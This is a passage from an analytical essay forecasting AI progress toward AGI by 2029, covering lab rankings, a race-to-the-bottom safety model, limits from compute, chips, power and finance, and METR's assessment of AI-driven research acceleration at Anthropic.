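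The choice of benchmarks can still change how large an advance looks. Anthropic calculates its own version of the index, probably with more programming and agent tasks, and on that version Mythos Preview looked like six months of progress in two. On Epoch's version it looked in line with the trend. A reader of Todd's post said that both results came from the same Anthropic scores, and that the second chart converted them so that OpenAI's and Google's models could be included. If that's right, Mythos was a huge jump for Anthropic but not for the field, because Anthropic had been behind.

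Revenue can mislead in the same way. By Todd's figures, the leading companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But this could have happened without either of the two main companies growing faster than before. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Growth from catching up ends once a company reaches the front. It is a separate question whether Anthropic's recent pace will last now that AI does so much of its research.

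### Who is ahead

Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra share the top of the ECI in late November. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models on its own mix of benchmarks, puts Fable 5.2 ahead at the model's most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leaders are tied at 62, according to Zvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

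OpenAI's charts show its new models reaching most scores at a much lower price than Anthropic's. Zvi finds that Astra can solve extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wanted, and that most users don't like it. Google released Gemini Neon at about the same time, and Zvi reports remarkably positive feedback in *AI #196*. He thinks Musk's effort, now part of SpaceX, should probably give up and supply computing power instead.

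The lead has changed hands often. OpenAI has held the top of the ECI for most of the time since GPT-4, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro took it in November 2025, and Anthropic is now level. On METR's chart, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic, back to OpenAI and back to Anthropic again between November 2025 and February 2026. The gaps are so small that some of those changes may be noise. For example, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the six hours it estimated for GPT-5.2.

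Chinese laboratories are further back. Epoch found at the start of 2026 that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, and that the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Most of China's leading models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, while the best American ones are not, so the gap between the countries is largely also the gap between open and closed models. The average covers only models up to 2025, and Chinese companies have fewer advanced chips, so the gap may have widened. But if an American laboratory finished in mid-2028, a Chinese one 14 months behind would finish before the end of 2029.

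All these comparisons use public models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three models that Anthropic had trained but not released when METR reported on 5 November. The first finished training in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes all three as better than anything the public had seen.

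The recent pace is one doubling every four months, so if a company keeps a model internal for that long, there is time for a full doubling before anyone else can measure it. One company could therefore have a real lead despite the tie at 62. It could also have none, because the other companies have unreleased models too, and no outsider has spent eleven weeks examining theirs.

### Why five competitors aren't five chances

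Having so many companies in the race raises the chance of success by 2029 more if their results are independent than if they succeed or fail together. Suppose there are five laboratories and each has a 10% chance of building AGI in any given year. One laboratory has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% chance of failing three years in a row, so its chance of finishing is 27%. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them fail in all three years is 0.9 to the power of 15, or 21%, which leaves a 79% chance that at least one finishes. If either all of them succeed or none does, the chance is still 27%.

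The true figure is probably much closer to 27%. The laboratories train similar models on similar chips, hire each other's staff and copy what works. OpenAI previewed o1, the first well-known model that reasons at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek had an open-weight rival by January 2025. LeCun believes today's methods lack something essential. If he is right, all five companies probably lack it, but if the methods are good enough, several companies will probably finish within months of each other.

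A slightly more realistic calculation starts with, say, a 50% chance that current methods can produce AGI at all. If they can, each of the five laboratories has a 20% chance of succeeding each year, independently of the others, and if they can't, none succeeds. Each laboratory's chance in the first year is still 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds within three years is now 48%. Even this calculation probably overstates how independent the laboratories are, since they watch each other so closely.

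The laboratories' progress is partly independent, since a company might find an important algorithm and keep it secret, or its AI might become useful for research a little before anyone else's. Anthropic apparently thinks it has secrets worth keeping. It told METR that the redactions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) removed "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Extra competitors therefore raise the odds, but by much less than the 79% figure implies.

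This arithmetic applies only to forecasts for a single named company. Metaculus asks when the first general AI system will appear anywhere, so its forecasters have already allowed for every competitor. Multiplying their probabilities by five would count the competitors twice.

The number of competitors may matter more for how carefully they work. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in "Racing to the Precipice", first circulated in 2013. In their model, each team has a fixed level of skill and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is not safe, there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to every team. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to each other team, where *e* is the enmity between teams.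 With an enmity of 1, a rival's safe win is worth no more to a team than a disaster.

Suppose every team knows the others' skill, and the best team leads the second by *d*. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the second team can overtake it only by setting its own just below *s* − *d*, which is then roughly its chance of a safe win. If it stays behind, its expected value is *s*(1 − *e*). It gains by overtaking when *s* − *d* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), that is, when *s* is greater than *d*/*e*. So the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is *d*/*e*. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. Halving the enmity or doubling the lead cuts it to 60%.

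In this model, the danger is close to its greatest when the leading teams are tied. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that adding teams can increase the danger and, more surprisingly, that it increases when teams know more about each other's abilities, as they do when every new AI system gets a public score.

The model can't be used to predict when a team will win, because it doesn't include time. Cutting safety raises a team's score, but converting that score into a finishing date would require a further assumption about how much time each unit of safety adds. Two equally matched teams would take the same risks in the model whether AGI was one year away or fifty.

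## Whether computing power keeps growing, and what else could hold progress back

A shortage of computing power could slow all the laboratories at once, because they depend on the same few chip makers. Many forecasts of AGI by 2029 extend trends from years when computing power grew several-fold annually. That growth will probably last until about 2028. After that, it would be too expensive to sustain unless AI were transforming the economy.

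### From computing power to dates

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. The lowest estimates of the gain from better algorithms are about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) puts that gain at roughly 3.5 times a year.

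Effective compute is the product of the two, so it grows 15-fold a year (5 × 3). A thousandfold gain then takes 2.6 years, which is the logarithm of 1,000 divided by the logarithm of 15. If the growth of training compute halves, meaning each doubling takes twice as long, its yearly factor falls from 5 to the square root of 5, about 2.2. Times in the table run from the end of November 2026.

| | Training compute, per year | Algorithms, per year | Effective compute, per year | Time to a thousandfold gain | Date |
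|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 5x | 3x | 15x | 2.6 years | Mid-2029 |
| Compute growth halves | 2.2x | 3x | 6.7x | 3.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| Both halve | 2.2x | 1.7x | 3.9x | 5.1 years | Start of 2032 |

The thousandfold gain is only an example, because nobody knows how much effective compute AGI needs. If it needs a hundred times today's amount, only the last row misses the 2029 deadline, but if it needs a million times, every row misses it.

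The last row assumes that algorithms improve more slowly when computing power does. Whitfill and his co-authors explain why they might. Their model has two obstacles that Cotra also allows for, the need for experiments and the dwindling supply of easy discoveries:

growth rate of algorithms ∝ *E*^λ / *A*^β

where *E* is the computing power spent on experiments and *A* is how efficient the algorithms already are. λ sets how much extra experiments help, and β how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *E* grows steadily, *A* settles down to growing λ/β times as fast. If it grew any faster for long, the bottom of the fraction would outgrow the top and pull it back. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth of algorithms too. The time horizon follows both, so a doubling time of four months would become eight.

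The model implies that, if the algorithms stay fixed, each doubling of training compute should multiply the time horizon by the same factor. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes. A common slope accounted for 91% of the variation, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently each model had used its training compute. The trend levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't regard two families as decisive.

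They then used OpenAI's own spending projections, under which its computing power follows the old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly. This moved the projected date for AI to complete tasks that take a person a month, at a 50% success rate, from 2029 to 2033. At an 80% success rate, the delay was seven years.

Those dates already look too late because they extend METR's older, slower trend. If the task horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it has recently, it will reach one month in mid-2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then delay later, harder milestones instead.

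The model also leaves out labour, human or artificial, and so assumes that a software-only singularity can't happen. If AI is now adding as much research labour as Cotra thinks, leaving labour out entirely is hard to defend, though her own arithmetic gives computing power half the weight. In 2025, Kwa and colleagues expected limits on computing power to slow the growth of time horizons somewhat, and extra investment in algorithms to partly offset the slowdown.

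### The largest training run

The fivefold trend describes the biggest training runs, which may not have grown much lately. OpenAI released GPT-4.5, an unusually large model, in February 2025. GPT-5 came out six months later and was much better at most things, but Epoch AI (2025) concluded that it had used less training compute than GPT-4.5. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gave a best guess, with extremely wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's. The largest run that Epoch AI lists is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 25 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Companies rarely publish these numbers now.

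Meanwhile, time horizons grew faster than before. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause of Anthropic's recent acceleration.

Progress may still need much more computing power, because the companies' total supply kept growing quickly and they used it for other things. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and serving customers each take roughly a third of AI's electricity. A company can therefore quadruple its computing power without making its largest run any bigger. Outsiders generally think that OpenAI made GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 by further training one base model in different ways. The total computing power a company uses for research is probably a better guide for forecasters than its largest run, and Whitfill and his co-authors use that total.

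### Ord's argument about rising costs

Much of the improvement in newer models comes from reinforcement learning and inference compute. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses while answering, and it grows when the model thinks for longer. Toby Ord forecasts a slowdown from 2027, largely because of what these methods cost.

Ord's main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model in 2024. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes them. When o1 used 100 times as much inference compute, its score on AIME, a mathematics contest for American school students, rose from about 20% to 80%. Training it with 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the score only from about 33% to 66%. That is roughly half the gain, so matching the effect of 100 times as much inference would take 100 × 100, or 10,000, times as much reinforcement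 learning. Ord found that later OpenAI models fitted the same pattern.

Reinforcement learning does help, he argues, but mostly by teaching models to make good use of longer answers. A company can spread the cost of training over all its customers, but it has to pay for inference every time a model produces an answer. Once reinforcement learning is too expensive to expand much further, the only way left to improve results is more inference, which lets a model work on a problem for longer but doesn't make any single step better.

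Epoch AI agrees that reinforcement learning pays off largely through longer answers, but doubts that the costs will last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about five million. It charged more per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch's overall estimate is a fall of five to ten times a year for a given level of ability. If the first AI to do some job costs $50,000 a time, the faster rate brings that down to $500 in two years. (Epoch has also published falls of up to 900-fold a year, but it now considers those figures poor evidence here, partly because they leave out reasoning models.)

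The 10,000 figure is even less certain. OpenAI removed the numbers from the axis of its chart, so Ord had to estimate slopes from a few unlabelled points. Reinforcement learning was then a small part of OpenAI's costs, and the company had little reason to use it efficiently. In a later, much smaller experiment by other researchers, one reinforcement learning algorithm improved scores more than twice as steeply as another.

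Higher bills for running AI models don't necessarily mean worse value. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do larger tasks, which would use more computing power anyway. On the largest tasks they can complete half the time, the leading models cost about 3% as much as a person, and Redwood Research finds that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved.

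Epoch's reply is convincing about prices but less so about speed. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen remarkably fast, but that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. Making existing AI cheaper doesn't produce more capable AI. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a company's training budget, the company can expand it almost a hundredfold by shifting money from other parts of the budget, but after that only as fast as the budget grows. Ord could be right about this limit even if his figure of 10,000 is badly wrong.

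Cost also matters under LEAP's definition, which allows AGI to cost at most five times as much as human labour. A system that had the skills but cost 50 times as much would need its price to fall tenfold. At Epoch's rates that would take 12 to 17 months, so a system that appeared in spring 2029 would still be too expensive at the deadline.

### Data and time

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated how large a training run physical limits would allow by 2030. If training runs grew about fourfold a year, one in 2030 would use 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's did.

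| Limit | Largest run by 2030, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity across several sites | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 3,000 to 10 million |
| Delays within the computation | 150,000 to 5 million |

Epoch AI's researchers thought a training run as large as the trend implies would probably be possible. They expected electricity to become scarce first, then chips. *AI in 2030*, a later Epoch AI report, reached a similar view and listed a change in investor sentiment and tight regulation among the more credible reasons growth might slow.

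The estimate for data has by far the widest range. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of distinct text, and images, sound and video might triple the supply. It is uncertain how much of this is good enough to use and how many times a model can usefully train on the same data. At the low end of the estimate, data would limit training runs to about 120 times the size of Grok 4's. A company that had increased the size of its runs fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out in July 2025 would reach that limit in mid-2028. A forum post, *Slowdown After 2028*, predicts that natural text will run out around 2029. But a model that learns by practising needs good problems and a way to check its answers, and the amount of text on the web doesn't limit those. A shortage of data could therefore end the growth of training on web data before 2030 without ending progress.

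Time limits the size of a training run because the steps have to happen in order. The model must process each batch of data and learn from it before taking the next. Companies can make the batches bigger, but beyond a certain size the model learns less from the extra data. Past that point a larger run takes longer, however many chips they buy. This limit shouldn't hold anyone back before 2030, since even the low estimate of the largest run possible in the time available is 15 times what the trend requires.

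Companies could also let each training run last longer, and until 2024 the length of notable runs was growing by about 20% a year. Epoch AI doubted that runs would exceed a year, because their algorithms would go out of date. At a rate of threefold a year, algorithms improve 2.3-fold during a nine-month run. A nine-month run also has to start by the end of March 2029, on chips already installed, to finish by the end of that year.

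### Chips and who may buy them

Analysts usually count AI chips in equivalents of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip in 2023. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Quarterly sales, measured this way, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown, but they aren't statistically significant.

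If the total also grows 2.5-fold a year, it will reach nearly 800 million by the end of 2029. At that rate, the 2024 study's central guess that one developer could use 100 million for a single run by 2030 looks possible. Memory may be the hardest part to supply. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, makes up 63% of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52% in early 2024.

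The leading laboratories have been able to grow faster than the chip industry because they started with a small share of its output. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If those rates continue and Anthropic matches OpenAI's, a 20% share doubles by mid-2028 and reaches about 80% by the end of 2030. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* now puts the world's growth at only 2.6-fold a year, and at that rate the two companies would reach 80% by early 2029. They couldn't grow faster than the industry for long after that, and Google, Meta and others would also want chips.

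AI companies need chips both to serve customers and to do research. By May 2026, the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% since the start of the year. That month, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* judged that a shortage was probably near if demand kept growing as it had. Better software and hardware help meet demand, and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November. But a company short of chips still has to choose between doing research and serving the customers who pay for it.

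Export controls affect who gets the chips more than how many there are. In late November 2026 Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, halted shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. According to press reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), the halt followed tighter American rules against China's use of data centres abroad, and chips not approved for export to China had turned up in data centres there. Epoch AI says trade records are also consistent with more than $3 billion of chips having reached China through Malaysia.

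The halt will hurt some large projects. One Malaysian site was on course for about 490,000 H100 equivalents by October, nearly half as many as the biggest American one. If the restrictions last, Chinese laboratories will probably fall further behind. But the restrictions should do little to delay the first AGI if an American company builds it, because American buyers would buy the chips that Nvidia can't ship elsewhere.

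### Electricity

According to the 2024 study, a training run in 2030 that kept to the trend would need about six gigawatts, the output of several large nuclear reactors. In the study's central case, American AI data centres would have about 30 gigawatts by then, and the best-supplied company might get a third of that. OpenAI has been growing faster than this implies. According to Epoch AI, its power capacity rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" range. If OpenAI meets that forecast, it will have as much power in 2027 as the study projected for the leading company in 2030, though some of it will be outside the United States.

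The largest data centres may not keep growing as fast as they have. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing power at one data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Colossus 2, which belongs to Musk's SpaceX, was due to take the record in July 2026 with 1.1 million H100 equivalents. On the plans known in June, no other site would beat it until a Google one reaches two million in October 2027. Meta's Hyperion would then lead in January 2028 with 3.7 million, but if the trend continued, the record would be at least five million by then. Developers may have sites that Epoch hasn't found, and companies can divide a training run between several sites, so this is only a mild warning that growth could slow.

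A grid connection can be harder to get than land. Anthropic's partner Fluidstack, for instance, is spreading 1.43 gigawatts of new capacity over five sites with several developers, who bring power connections and permits that would otherwise take years to assemble. Companies can also pay for their own gas or solar plants, but the 2024 study estimated that a rapid expansion of that kind would take three to five years. An expansion decided on today would be ready in late 2029 at the earliest, too late for a training run that has to finish that year, so the electricity for AI in 2029 will have to come mainly from projects already under way.

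That makes 2030 a reasonable guess for when power becomes a serious limit. Epoch also considered power a more likely obstacle than chips or money in an April 2025 paper, which PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* summarises. Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer would need nine gigawatts by June 2030.

### Money

Money now looks more likely than electricity to run short first, although it is plentiful at the moment. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI.

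Much of the money comes from lenders. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, its revenue was running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided for it. About $34.5 billion of this pays for Google's AI chips, which a specially created company buys and leases to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of the protected debt pays 5.75% interest, while the unprotected $4.5 billion pays 8.5%, partly because its holders are also repaid last. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit. Lenders do seem willing, but they were mostly relying on Broadcom's credit, and Broadcom can't guarantee every AI company's debt.

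Revenue has also grown fast. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, though growth may have slowed during the year. Investors' enthusiasm has been uneven, and in November Anthropic's shares fell below their offer price within days of going on sale.

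Growth will be harder to sustain once the two companies run out of spare chips to absorb. Spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world economy. In June the five biggest cloud companies were on track to be spending more than their operations bring in by the third quarter. Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth without those spare chips would require total spending to more than double every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that means over $2 trillion in 2028 and over $4 trillion in 2029, which Epoch thinks feasible only if AI has begun to accelerate economic growth dramatically. *Slowdown After 2028* likewise argues that funding can't sustain the pace beyond about 2029 without a transformative commercial success. According to The Information, capital is already the main bottleneck.

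This limit would slow progress most if AGI were not about to arrive anyway, because an AI close to AGI in 2028 would probably be earning enough to justify another doubling. The exception is an AI that is excellent at research inside a laboratory before it is much use to customers.

Epoch expects no sudden "wall" in 2029, because companies could still train new models on the chips they had, and would keep buying better chips even if their spending stayed flat. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated how slower growth in computing power and staff would affect one of its scenarios. In the original scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. With slower growth, this happens between mid-2028 and mid-2030, roughly six months to a year later.

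The rates in the first table lead to a similar result. If effective compute grows 15-fold in 2027, and a shortage of money or chips then halves its exponential growth rate from January 2028, it will grow 3.9-fold in each of the next two years, or 15-fold in total. By the end of 2029 it will reach the level that the old trend would have reached a year earlier. A forecast of AGI in mid-2028 would therefore move to the end of that year, and only forecasts already set in 2029 would move past the deadline.

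## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI is probably speeding up research at Anthropic, but nobody knows exactly how much. The AI Futures Project based its 2027 dates largely on METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. AI can speed up research without setting off an intelligence explosion, because each discovery may make the next one harder to find.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

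Public rankings leave out models that a laboratory has not released, so METR collected data on such models inside Anthropic. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff held around 15 interviews and studied Anthropic's internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

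The data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and the past efficiency of Anthropic's algorithms. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. It audited records and interviewed people, so it depended on Anthropic's own test results.

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). METR put public and unreleased models on one timeline by dating each unreleased model from the day most employees could use it. Scores rose 1.9 times as steeply after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), which means Anthropic made about two years of progress at the old pace in one year.

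That interval makes the result look more certain than it is, because it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models or the assumptions used to build the index. One assumption is about how hard the tasks are. If a new model solves ten problems that the last one couldn't, the size of the improvement depends on how much harder those ten were, and no test measures that directly. Brinsa reports that other assumptions about difficulty gave accelerations from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR thought most of them fitted the data about equally well.

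The estimate also depends on which companies are included. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would account for part of the apparent acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, which would make it fairer to compare Anthropic only with itself.

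METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled since the period from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to a factor of 1.3 or 3. The judgement also draws on non-public evidence. Most of the team accepted it, but not all.

### How much of the increase is due to AI

A company can also speed up by buying far more computing power, hiring more people or finding an unusually good idea. METR has ruled out faster growth in training compute, which makes the acceleration more surprising, because some other input to the research must have grown a great deal.

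One researcher told METR in an interview that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the acceleration. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it calls this substantially uncertain and thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff also disagreed about AI's share.

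If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9 in an acceleration of 1.9 times, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the figure that Lifland and colleagues took from the report. The same calculation gives only 1.3 when applied to the 1.4 for all developers.

METR names three ways in which it may have overestimated the acceleration. uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of its summary, lists them as follows:

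- Causes other than AI may have contributed more than METR allowed for.
- The AECI concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may not reflect progress on vaguer work.
- Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

METR could also have underestimated the speedup. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, Anthropic may automate more of its research, and the AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

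METR found no serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding because its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detail. This is a good reason not to base a forecast on the assumption that there will be no bottlenecks.

The redactions make this harder to check. According to Zvi, the full report that METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together, so publishing everything might not have settled the argument. For now, the public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic has sped up, but the claim that AI is the main reason depends much more on METR's judgement.

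### What Anthropic had already said

Anthropic had been making more cautious statements for months. In April, when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview, it said AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of its progress. In its public risk report in August, it said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) notes that by then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic added to its products and systems.

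METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in that version. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", which seems right. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

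Anthropic may still have been right that AI hadn't doubled the pace. METR's figure of two includes every cause of the acceleration, and its guess at AI's share implies a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone, even in October. But a reader of the public report wouldn't have known how close the company thought AI was to doubling the pace.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In May, METR (2026) had found that Anthropic didn't adequately support the conclusion of its previous risk report, from February. Anthropic had relied on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR objected to the sample size, the vague questions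 and their framing. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

In its technical documents for two later models, Anthropic estimated an acceleration of at least 1.5 times for Claude Opus 5.5, in September, and about 1.7 times for Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR arrived at 1.9 rather than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models. The two figures therefore reflect much the same trend at successive points, and the gap between them is not a concern.

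When Mythos Preview came out in April, Anthropic's scores already suggested a steeper trend. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times, if the change is placed at Claude Opus 4.5. But much of that rise came from Mythos, and a single excellent model could be a lucky jump, after which progress returns to its old pace. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could still make this case. The later unreleased models kept to the steeper trend, so a lasting change now looks more likely.

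Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, wrote on the day of METR's report that many of its conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but it was "hard to say exactly how much". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise that Anthropic would publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stood against its safety policy. That analysis would be most useful if it separated AI's contribution from the effects of hiring and showed how.

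### Why a researcher who is 12 times faster doesn't mean progress is

The 12x uplift that Anthropic's employees reported in October was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. They responded to informal Slack polls with emoji reactions. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, since people answered with little thought and may be bad at judging their own speed.

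Even if every answer were correct, the figure would measure labour uplift, or how many times more productive AI makes the people doing the research, rather than how much it accelerates the research itself. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* makes this precise with a thought experiment. Imagine that a company could give up all its AI assistance and in return have every technical employee work four hours for every hour that passes, without getting tired. If the company would be equally happy with either, the uplift is four. The speed-up has to cover meetings, thinking and writing as well as code. Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached four at the time of Mythos.

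The amount of code written gives a less subjective estimate of the uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, worked out what the eightfold increase would imply if the new code were as good as the old. He supposes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. In the simplest economic model, the uplift is then the square root of the increase in code:

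uplift = 8^½ ≈ 2.8

The square root appears because writing code is only half of the job. A researcher who gets eight times as much code written still has to decide what to write and interpret the results.

The answer hardly changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other. Economists describe this with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. When it is low, the two kinds of work are like left and right shoes, and more of one is of little use without the other. When it is high, they are more like butter and margarine. These are the results of Kwa's model for three values:

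| σ | Speed of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Labour uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

In the first row, more code is useful only once researchers have done other work, so they spend little time coding. To produce eight times as much code, they must be coding extremely fast. In the last row, coding is now so productive that they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller increase in speed is enough. These differences largely cancel out.

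The quality of the code matters much more. In a METR trial in early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished change when they were allowed to use AI. Kwa's central guess is that Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as wordy as before, which would make the real increase about 4.4 times and the uplift 2.1. Researchers may also produce code they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's colleague Nate Rush thought that AI code could be 1.5 times as wordy and that perhaps half of it could have very little value. That would make the real increase about 2.7 times and the uplift 1.6.

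Kwa's own central estimate was about 2.5, and he expected AI's help with other work to raise it. He wrote in July, before most of the models that METR studied had finished training, so the uplift may well be higher by now, but 12 is nearly five times his estimate.

The uplift then has to go through a second square root, because faster researchers still have to share the same chips. If labour and computing power matter equally, as in Cotra's calculation, and the supply of chips is fixed:

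research acceleration = (labour uplift)^½

An acceleration of 1.7 therefore requires an uplift of 1.7 × 1.7, or about 2.9. That is close to what Kwa gets from code alone. The employees' figure of 12 would mean an acceleration of about 3.5, much more than METR attributes to AI.

Cotra's own calculation requires a larger uplift because she applies the square root only to progress in algorithms. For total progress to be 1.7 times as fast, algorithms must improve 2.4 times as fast, which takes an uplift of 2.4 × 2.4, or nearly six. That is about half the employees' figure, even before allowing for harder discoveries.

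Kwa's figures also fit METR's view that causes other than AI were important in late 2025. Code per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. Taking the square root twice gives speedups of about 1.3, 1.6 and 1.7 times, so AI was probably not helping enough in late 2025 to explain a doubling by itself.

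### Whether the acceleration can sustain itself

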